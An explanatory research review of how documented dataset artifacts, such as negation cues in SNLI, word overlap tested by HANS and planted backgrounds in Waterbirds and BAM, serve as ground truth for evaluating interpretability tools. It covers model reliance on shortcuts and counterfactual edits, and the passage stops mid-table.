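# Using documented dataset artifacts as ground truth for testing interpretability tools

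## What are dataset artifacts, and why test interpretability tools on them?

A dataset artifact is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but not in the task the dataset is meant to represent. A model trained on that dataset can score well by relying on the artifact, without learning much of the task. Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a trained model bases its outputs on. If researchers already know that a model depends on a particular artifact, they can test whether a tool finds it.

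Some of the best-documented artifacts come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). The Stanford NLI corpus, SNLI, holds more than half a million such pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. One caption describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the one that might be true, the worker added that she sells the sticks to provide for her family. The false sentence was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

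Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, use this example to show three habits. To write a true sentence, workers drop detail, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with an "at least" phrase. For a sentence that might be true, they add a purpose or an adjective. For a false one, the quickest way is to use a negation or say that the people in the photo are sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Sentence length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some of these patterns may come from SNLI's guidelines, whose sample answers included "animals outdoors" for the true sentence and "to catch a stick" for the neutral one.

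Each of the workers' sentences is an acceptable example on its own, but their distribution is so skewed that a person could often guess the answer without reading the premise.

### How much the hypothesis gives away

Two groups measured the leak in 2018 by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network of a type then common for NLI, with the premise removed. Both groups tested SNLI and its successor MultiNLI (MNLI), which draws its premises from many genres.

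| Evaluation data | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 53.9% | 55.5% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 55.2% | 35.2% |

The leak depends on the dataset rather than on NLI itself. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and on four of them it did no better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. Automatically constructed datasets can leak too. On one that researchers had converted from another language task, the classifier reached 86.6%, above the best result then reported for any system (80.6%).

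To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed for each word *w* and label *l* the share of hypotheses containing the word that carry the label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

A word with a value near 1 is a "give-away". In SNLI's training hypotheses, the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the label contradiction (Román Jaimes, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*). Topics can give away the label as well as grammar can: 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *HypoNLI*). A classifier that used only such short patterns as features got 64.4% on SNLI, not far below fastText. But Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most telling words are fairly rare. The artifact in SNLI consists of many small cues, of which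 negation is the best known.

Early evidence suggests that language models write data with stronger artifacts than crowd workers do. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions as SNLI's workers. They then trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on the resulting hypotheses without the premises. It reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's sentences, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on a matching portion of SNLI. GPT-4 had written "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) report that ten well-chosen words are enough for over 60% accuracy on any of the three machine-written sets, whereas on SNLI ten words barely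 beat always guessing the most common label. A classifier trained on the human sentences also did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones. GPT-4's sentences seem to contain many of the same patterns as the workers' sentences, but more consistently.

Those models date from 2023 and the study left their output unfiltered, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to a carefully made dataset today. The general problem persists, though. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to try to tell right answers from wrong ones in 14 benchmarks, using only six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. They report AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.821 for MedHallu, a medical benchmark with model-written wrong answers,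 0.641 for MultiNLI and 0.591 for SNLI.

Explicit instructions to avoid known cues may reduce artifacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write one batch of hypotheses in the style of MultiNLI and another under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. The researchers then deleted every noun and tested eight large language models on the remaining text. All eight kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style batch. When the researchers instead deleted the function words, which carry many of the cues, the models kept more of their performance on the other batch. The items were new, so the models cannot have memorised them.

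Some recent datasets appear free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture, reports that models without the premise scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the score is an F1, which combines precision and recall. If the F1 is averaged over the labels, a model that always gives the same answer would score well below 33% whether or not the hypotheses contained cues.

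### Artifact, shortcut and reliance

A hypothesis-only result shows that a dataset contains a usable cue, but not how a model will behave when it has both sentences. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, based on an artifact in the data, that a trained model has learned. Experimenters can measure *reliance*, which means that the model's output changes when someone adds or removes the cue and keeps the rest of the input the same.

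Liu and colleagues split SNLI's test items by whether the give-away patterns agreed with the correct label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 98.9% where all the patterns agreed and 75.8% where all of them pointed to a wrong label. This 23-point gap makes it likely that RoBERTa relies on the patterns, but does not quite establish it, because the two groups contain different sentences. An entailed hypothesis with a "no" in it, for example, may simply be harder.

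A better way to expose a shortcut is to construct cases where it must fail. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for word overlap. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from its premise is usually entailed. The training set has 2,158 examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this artifact, because it depends on both sentences. The paper's test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It covers the general overlap rule and two narrower versions, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for those that are a complete grammatical unit within it. The rule gives the wrong answer for half the pairs, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", and the right answer for the rest.

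McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four answered "entailment" nearly every time. On examples where the rule fails, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult (76% correct), but they did about equally well whether the rule worked or failed, so their errors were different from the models'. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data removed most of the models' failures, which suggests that the failures came more from the training set than from the models' limited capacity.

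The behaviour is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, an ordinary BERT scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where general word overlap is misleading. The error margin on the second score is as large as the score. The fine-tuned baselines in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS examples as entailment. The shortcut's effect varies with sentence structure, however. McCoy and colleagues' BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object but 39% on sentences with two nouns joined by "and".

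### Backgrounds in images

In photographs, the usual artifact is the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. They first ran an image version of the hypothesis-only test by training models on images with the object removed. These models still classified ordinary photographs with roughly 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

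To measure how much models rely on backgrounds, they cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image of the same class, then onto one from a random class. Since both versions are pasted, traces of the editing cannot explain a difference between them. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones for models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for models trained only on the nine classes. ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 82.3% to 76.3% under the broader training and from 89.9% to 75.6% under the narrower one. So the same architecture can rely on backgrounds to quite different degrees depending on its training data. More accurate models tended to depend on backgrounds less, even though they were also better at using them.

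ImageNet's backgrounds, like the negations in SNLI, are *natural artifacts*, which arose when people collected the data and were documented by researchers afterwards. A *planted artifact* is a cue that researchers add on purpose and tie to the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) planted one in Waterbirds, a dataset they built to study training methods in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, so a model that ignored the bird and classified the background would be right on 95% of the training images.

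Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the rare combinations are common enough to measure. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by the training proportions, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Sagawa and colleagues similarly grouped MultiNLI's sentence pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". BERT's accuracy there was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Waterbirds has the advantage that an experimenter can test directly whether a model relies on the background, by putting the same bird on each one.

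### What the tools take in and give out

The four relevant families of tools produce different kinds of output, so "finding the artifact" means something different for each.

*Feature attribution* takes a trained model, one input and the model's prediction, and gives each word or pixel a score meant to reflect how important it was to that prediction. On images, the scores form a heatmap. If a model labelled the bamboo-stick sentence a contradiction because of its negation, the word "not" should get a high score.

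*Training-example ranking* takes a model, its training data and one prediction, and lists the training examples that most affected that prediction. The usual technique, influence functions, estimates how the prediction would change if a given example had counted slightly more or less in training. The list doesn't identify the cue, so a person has to read through it and notice, say, that most of the top examples contain "nobody".

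*Concept methods* work with properties that people have names for, such as "water". Many take a model and sample images of a concept, and return a number for how strongly the concept affects the model's prediction of a class. Others take a long list of candidate concepts and return the names that best match what the model uses.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network trained on the internal activations of the model under study. For each input, it represents those activations using a few features from a large set. The features are unlabeled, so a person or another model has to label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it.

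### The logic of the test

Interpretability tools are hard to judge because usually nobody knows what the model used to reach its answer. A heatmap that highlights the bird in a photo looks convincing, but it may be wrong if the model relied on the water. Artifacts are useful for testing because they are cues a sensible person wouldn't expect a model to use. In the best-known case, an image classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. A tool that only reproduces human expectations will miss such a cue. A documented artifact gives researchers *ground truth*, an independently established answer they can score the tool against. The test has four steps, and each depends on an assumption.

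1. Researchers choose a cue they already know. They assume that it really lies outside the task, and that they have identified it correctly. Neither is automatic. A dog is in fact an animal, as Gururangan and colleagues note, so the word "animal" is partly a give-away and partly sound inference. Negation, for its part, occurs alongside many other cues in SNLI.

2. They obtain a model that relies on the cue. The tempting assumption is that training on data with the artifact is enough. It may not be, since a model can leave an available artifact unused, and the safer course is to edit the cue in and out and watch the output.

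3. They run the tool on the model. This assumes that the tool's output can express the cue at all. A score for each word can single out "not", but the overlap rule that HANS tests is a relation between two sentences and has no one word to point to.

4. They compare the output with the known cue and give it a score. Here they assume that a high score depends on what the model does. A tool that marked negation words in every model would pass any test in which all the models relied on negation. To catch such false alarms, researchers need a comparison model that does not use the cue. Xiao and colleagues had one, trained on randomised backgrounds, and its heatmaps did seem to give more weight to the objects, though they show this for only two images and judge it by eye.

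## Does a model use every artifact in its training data?

No, a model may learn an artifact only weakly or not at all, even though the training data makes that shortcut available. This affects any test that uses the artifact as ground truth. Suppose researchers train a classifier on MultiNLI, where negation predicts contradiction, and an attribution tool gives "not" a low score. If the classifier relies on negation, the tool has missed that reliance. If it doesn't, the tool is right, but a scorer who looks only at the dataset will mark it wrong. Comparing several tools this way could rank the less accurate ones higher.

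### What a strong hypothesis-only score leaves open

A classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses reaches almost 70% accuracy. It never had a premise to learn from, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much ordinary models, which see both premise and hypothesis, rely on artifacts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the classifier to a person learning from flawed exercises. The learner has to exploit the flaws if the teacher hides the relevant half of each exercise, but may learn the task properly when given the whole exercise.

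They trained two versions of RoBERTa on SNLI. The version given only the hypotheses got 70% of the test items right, compared with 91% for the version given both sentences. The full model therefore uses the premise for some items, but it might still rely on the hypothesis alone wherever that is enough. To test this, they took items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed, without changing the hypothesis. In one item, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which turns a contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

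The resulting set has 600 examples. Half come from SNLI, with 50 for each way of turning one label into another. The other half come from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. One author wrote the edits, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.78 on the SNLI half, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The full RoBERTa model had the following accuracy on the SNLI half:

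| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A bag-of-words model given both sentences got only 16% on these examples, so obvious word cues in the new premises cannot explain RoBERTa's success. On the other task, RoBERTa got 75–76%.

Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%, which is true of the SNLI average (73%) and of five of the six kinds of edit. But when a neutral example became an entailment, RoBERTa got only 42% (21 of 50) right, not much better than guessing among three labels. We would expect this if RoBERTa relied on the length and added detail typical of neutral hypotheses. These examples may instead be harder, since a premise has to support every detail of a hypothesis to entail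 it. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The edits also show only whether a new premise can overrule the cue, not whether the cue has any influence. A model could give negation considerable weight and still get most of these examples right, because the new premise outweighs it. The paper's conclusion allows for this by describing hypothesis-only scores as "agnostic warning signs", which give reason to suspect that a model ignores the premise but cannot prove it.

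### Swapping in a random premise

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) applied an easier-to-run test to many more models and reached a more mixed conclusion. The test took the items a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from the dataset, and counted how often the answer changed. A pair of unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so a model that keeps its old answer is probably relying on the hypothesis.

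The share of answers that changed depended heavily on the dataset. It was between 97% and 100% for models fine-tuned on RTE, a small NLI dataset, and between 46.9% and 81.8% for models fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The lowest figure came from a T5 model that had hardly learned the task. Its ordinary accuracy was 60.9%, about the same as that of the best hypothesis-only classifier. Without that model, the MultiNLI range starts at 64.3%, so the other models kept between 18% and 36% of their answers when the premise had become irrelevant. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate than the smaller one on MultiNLI but changed its answer less often.

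A strong partial-input baseline was a poor predictor of these results. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, a model given the question and an unrelated passage scored up to 98.5%. This baseline was generous, because the correct answer had been inserted into the unrelated passage. Ordinary models trained on SQuAD 2.0 still changed about 98% or more of their answers when the input was swapped. Where the baseline was weak, models did well on the swap test, with a few exceptions.

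Examples in a prompt may also encourage shortcuts. GPT-3's accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% with no worked examples to 77.4% with nine, while the share of answers that changed after a swap fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

The swap test can miss shortcuts. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap will change its answer and pass. The test also doesn't suit SNLI, whose premises are photo captions. Two captions about "a man" often contradict each other, and when Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 random pairs, only 70% were really neutral. They therefore left SNLI out, so their results do not directly contradict the earlier ones. RoBERTa-base got 73% of the edited SNLI examples right and changed 73% of its answers on MultiNLI. These are different measurements, but I read both as suggesting that models use the premise most of the time and rely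 on the hypothesis alone in a substantial minority of cases.

### What a weak baseline leaves out

A weak baseline does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made the point with a doctored version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

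| Label | Code word in premise + code word in hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so a classifier needs both sentences to use the code. With both, it can determine every label from the code words alone.

SNLI seems to contain milder cases. A BERT model got 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. When Feng and colleagues gave it the hypothesis and just the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, so with the extra noun it solved about 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these items, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." Children near a camera are usually smiling in the training captions, so the model answers contradiction. A model that combined "camera" with "crying" and never checked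 whether the boy was smiling would be using a shortcut, even if the guess is sensible and based on a word the model is supposed to read. No hypothesis-only test would reveal this shortcut.

This creates a second way for an answer key to be wrong. If a tool reports that a model relies on "camera" and the researchers' list of artifacts contains only hypothesis words, they will record a false alarm even though the tool may be right.

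### Testing cues one at a time

To measure reliance on a particular cue, researchers can make *counterfactual edits*, minimal changes that remove or add only that cue. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates this for text classifiers. On MultiNLI the procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One such rule checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. From 5,000 examples GPT-4o produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty rules.

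2. The program runs every rule on the examples, which it has split into two parts. A rule survives if it predicts a label in one part and does so again in the other. The strength of the link is an odds ratio: the odds of the label when the rule is true, divided by the odds when it is false. The program ranks the survivors by odds ratio, coverage and precision, drops overlapping ones, and keeps ten.

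3. It then looks at the trained model's answers on examples where a cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the model gives the cue's label unusually often there, the cue goes on to the next step.

4. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The Python rule confirms that the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label of the new pair without knowing what it should be, and the program rejects edits where the label has changed.

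5. For each surviving pair, the program computes the change in the model's probability for the cue's label:

   Δp = p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example)

The cue counts as used if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test comparing each edited example with its original gives a p-value below 0.01.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. The average changes in the table are evidently BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the cues it did not use.

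| Cue | Predicts | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Average change (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
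| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in just one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
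| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to which cues a model uses. The three word-overlap cues have some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects. All ten cues passed step 3 for both models, so without the edits the researchers would have wrongly concluded that RoBERTa used all ten.

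Neither model is counted as using the cue with an odds ratio of 10.01. *UNMASK* presents this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance. The principle is right, but this is a weak example because the cue is rare and only 27 edited examples were available. The average change was −7.4 points, larger than for two of the cues that BERT is counted as using, but with so few examples the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It would be fairer to say that the cue was not shown to be used. A better example is the rule that looks for "is" or a similar word in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. The same 78 edits lowered BERT's probability of contradiction and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged (p = 0.91). Yet RoBERTa does rely on negation in the hypothesis in general, so the verdict can depend on exactly how researchers define the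 cue.

On sentiment classification, the procedure identified ten cues in each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. It had enough examples to test five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues, and it found no reliance on any of them, with average changes of 0.26 and 0.67 points respectively. However, the cues were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which express the sentiment that the task is about, so they are not artifacts in the usual sense. If an edit removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative, other words must express the judgement, and a model that reads sentiment competently will give the same answer. The result is therefore a useful check that the procedure doesn't find shortcuts everywhere, but it doesn't show a model ignoring an artifact. It also comes from a single training run of BERT.

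### How far to trust the edits

Most edits change more than one thing. When an example contains several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. This could matter a lot for the contradiction cues, most of which involve some form of negation.

Edits can also leave part of a cue behind. In one example about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis is that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form, because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, they "cannot" use it because the style is unknown. The program counts the negation as removed because its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A model that relies on negation might still respond to "cannot", in which case the test will underestimate its reliance.

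The most serious problem is that an edit may change the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline; in one, for example, "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits did change the label, and the model's predictions correctly changed with it, this alone could lower the average probability by as much as 10 points, about the size of many effects in the table. The true contribution is probably much smaller, because the shifts in meaning were slight. RoBERTa's results also count against this explanation. RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT, so a changed label should affect its predictions at least as much, but three sets of edits that affected BERT's predictions had little effect on RoBERTa's.

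### Same data, different shortcuts

A result for one fine-tuned BERT may not hold for another, even one trained on the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. Their accuracy on MultiNLI's own test items ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but on the HANS items where general word overlap is misleading, it ranged from 5% to 55%. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

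Some failures were much more uniform, and no run got more than 4% on passive sentences. Even the best run did little better than guessing on the overlap items as a whole. But the runs may differ in kind. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that relied on overlap and those that did better lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that gradually turning one kind of model into the other requires passing through models that do worse on the training task.

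The identical verdicts in three runs of *UNMASK* suggest, though from a small sample, that whether a model uses a cue varies less between runs than how strongly it uses it.

Reliance also depends on what else the model has learned. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In each run, they attached an irrelevant tag to every question of one kind. When the factual questions carried a tag resembling a web index entry, the model came to rely on it, searching the web on 40.1% of grade-school maths problems with the tag, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it. Tags resembling code, attached to the maths problems, were just as predictive in training but led to hardly any extra use of Python on factual questions.

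The likely reason is that the model had become much better at the factual questions during training but not at the maths. When Yang and colleagues put search-like tags on the maths problems instead, no shortcut formed. Code-like tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, so the fit between the tag's meaning and the tool also seems to matter.

Two papers on images suggest that models rely on some artifacts more than others. *MiMu* (2025) reports that models relied strongly on backgrounds but only weakly on watermarks. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models rely less on a cue if it was unreliable early in training.

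Two models can differ widely in how much they rely on a nearly perfect cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark that asks language models to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. In one group of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning happens to stop at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Qwen models fine-tuned on these logs scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. Accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 31 to 36 points for the one with 8 billion. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on these labels, lost 4 and 9 points, respectively.

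Two details of this experiment are useful for designing such tests. First, a simple word-based classifier that could not see where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points when given the same added text, which gives a rough idea of how much damage the text does by itself. Second, the fine-tuned models moved their answer to the new last step at most 8.4% of the time, and mostly picked some other wrong step after the error. A test that counted only answers following the cue would therefore have missed most of their reliance on it.

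### What to check before using a natural artifact as ground truth

Researchers who want to use an artifact such as negation in MultiNLI as ground truth need to show that the model relies on it, using the exact trained model they will give to the tool. A published result for the same architecture is not enough.

Counterfactual edits should leave other known cues unchanged as far as possible, and people should confirm that the correct label is still the same. A control edit of about the same size that keeps the cue shows how much rewriting alone changes the model's output.

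The number of examples matters most when the result is negative. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small, relative to its spread, as that of the 10.01 cue, researchers would need roughly 80 edited examples at the usual 5% significance level and about 120 at the 1% level that *UNMASK* uses. If a larger test rules out any effect big enough to matter, the model can serve as a comparison for catching false alarms.

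An average effect may also hide large differences between inputs. Attribution scores and training-example rankings explain single predictions, so for these tools the answer key should contain only examples where the model's output changes when the cue is edited. If a tool reports a cue that isn't in the key, researchers should test that cue with edits before counting it as a false alarm.

This work can be inexpensive; one full run of discovery and editing in *UNMASK* cost $9.54 in language model fees. It is harder to separate negation, overlap and length, because they are correlated in natural data, so many researchers plant a cue of their own instead.

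## How can a model be made to rely on a known cue?

Researchers can plant a cue unrelated to the rest of the data, such as a watermark on half the photographs. But a model can ignore a planted cue just as it can ignore a natural one. Researchers have addressed this with increasingly strict methods, from comparing models that differ in their reliance on the cue to setting a network's weights by hand.

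### Comparing two models on the same images

It is hard to say exactly how important a feature is to a model, but easier to build two models and know which one depends on it more. Yang and Kim (2019) used this idea in BAM, a test they introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them at random positions onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for each combination of object and scene. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, and tested both with parts of the image missing.

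| Test images | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the object model needs the objects and the scene model does not. A good attribution method should therefore give a dog's pixels higher scores in the object model than in the scene model. Yang and Kim call the difference between the two average scores the model contrast score. A tool that highlights dogs equally in both models scores near zero, so the measure catches one kind of false alarm, which is highlighting an object the model doesn't need.

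Two other measures test for false alarms within a single model. The input dependence rate uses the scene model. Removing the pasted object made this model more confident on 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly, so the object should receive a lower attribution than the scenery it covers. The rate is the share of images where it does, and randomly chosen regions give about 50%. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim pasted in a dog and adjusted its pixels until the model's output was almost the same as without it, although the dog was still plainly visible. The attribution in that region should then change by no more than 10%.

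TCAV, a concept method, had the highest contrast score, closely followed by GradCAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, had the best input dependence rates. Most of the other methods highlighted the irrelevant dog in over 80% of the examples. The plain gradient did well on both single-model measures but had a low contrast score, so the choice of measure affects which tool looks best.

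Yang and Kim also varied how informative a cue was. They trained ten scene models on images with a dog in every bamboo forest. The models differed in how many of the other nine kinds of scene also had dogs, from none to all. They then tested each model on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

| Kinds of scene with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
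| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The paper describes the dog's importance as generally decreasing from left to right, but the figures look more like a single step. Removing the dog lowers the score by 14 to 21 points in the first six models and by almost nothing in the last four. This supports comparing a model from the first group with one from the second, but not ranking models within either group.

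For the first model, the dog is a perfect cue for a bamboo forest, yet the model still recognised 78% of the forests without it. BAM can therefore show that the dog should get more attribution in this model than in one where dogs are everywhere, but not how much.

### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

The ground truth would be more definite if a model used only one known cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried to create such a model by placing every bird in a dataset on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. They trained a small image network on these pictures and tested it on backgrounds with no animals. It got 97% right, the same as with the animals present. They concluded that the network had learned the backgrounds and that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background.

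They compared heatmaps from 15 methods with this answer using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They used two versions of the answer key:

- The strict key gives full weight to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, two variants of the gradient method, scored only 0.06 and 0.08.
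- The relaxed key weights the strict one by the method's own heatmap for the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

The paper takes both sets of scores as evidence that the methods identify the background. Random noise scores almost zero, so the heatmaps contain some signal. But VarGrad has the highest score on the relaxed key and the second lowest on the strict one, probably because the relaxed key partly compares a method with itself. A method can therefore score well by giving similar heatmaps with and without the animal, even if they show little of the background. The scores also come only from the model trained on planted backgrounds, so they don't measure false alarms.

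Tests of concept methods can be similarly circular. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measure a concept's importance by hiding it in an image, and their main ground truth also comes from hiding concepts. They acknowledge that this could inflate their method's scores and ran an additional experiment to address it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether people could use the heatmaps. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most of them with some experience of machine learning, and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. One of the models had learned from images in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and a highway for pugs. The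 mean ratings were as follows:

| Heatmap method | Normal model | Model trained on planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
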